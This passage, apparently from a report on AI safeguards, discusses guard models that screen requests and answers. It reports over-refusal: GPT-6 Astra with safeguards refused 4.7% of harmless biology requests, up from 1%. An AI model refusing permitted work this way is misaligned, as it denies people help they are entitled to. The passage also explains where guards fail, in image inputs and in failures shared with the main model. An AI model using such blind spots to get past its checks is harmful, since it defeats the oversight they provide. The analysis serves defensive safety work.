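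Llama Guard 4 accepts images, but it scored 29 points lower on tasks with images than on text. An older version, Llama Guard 3 Vision, scored zero on two test sets for judging whether an image is harmful. Good performance on text therefore doesn't guarantee that a guard model can handle images, and the same is true of the models that guards protect.

People who favour training on attacks can fairly reply that a guard needs the same data. Wang and colleagues built their set by filtering 238 million candidate images down to about 747,000, then generating requests and answers to go with them. Scores rose with every increase in training data they tried. A developer who wants a guard for audio or video has to collect or produce harmful recordings, much as for refusal training. Zhu and colleagues' OmniGuard set covers only five of the 15 combinations of modalities.

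Training examples for a guard model need only labels, not good replies, but labeling is hard when the harm comes from a combination of inputs, such as text and a picture. Checking answers also helps less in those cases, because an answer may look harmless without the picture.

How much a guard adds depends on whether it fails on the same requests as the main model. Take the weak format again, where the model gives a harmful answer 40% of the time, and add a guard that fails on 30% of requests in that format. If the guard's failures are unrelated to the model's, 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of requests succeed. If the guard fails only on requests the model also fails on, 30% succeed, and the guard stops only a quarter of the harmful answers. Such overlap is likely when both start from similar vision-language models or are trained on the same examples, so a developer gains most from a guard whose encoder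 and training data differ from the main model's.

Guards also refuse harmless requests. OpenAI reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6 Astra together with its safeguards on biology requests. The model and safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.
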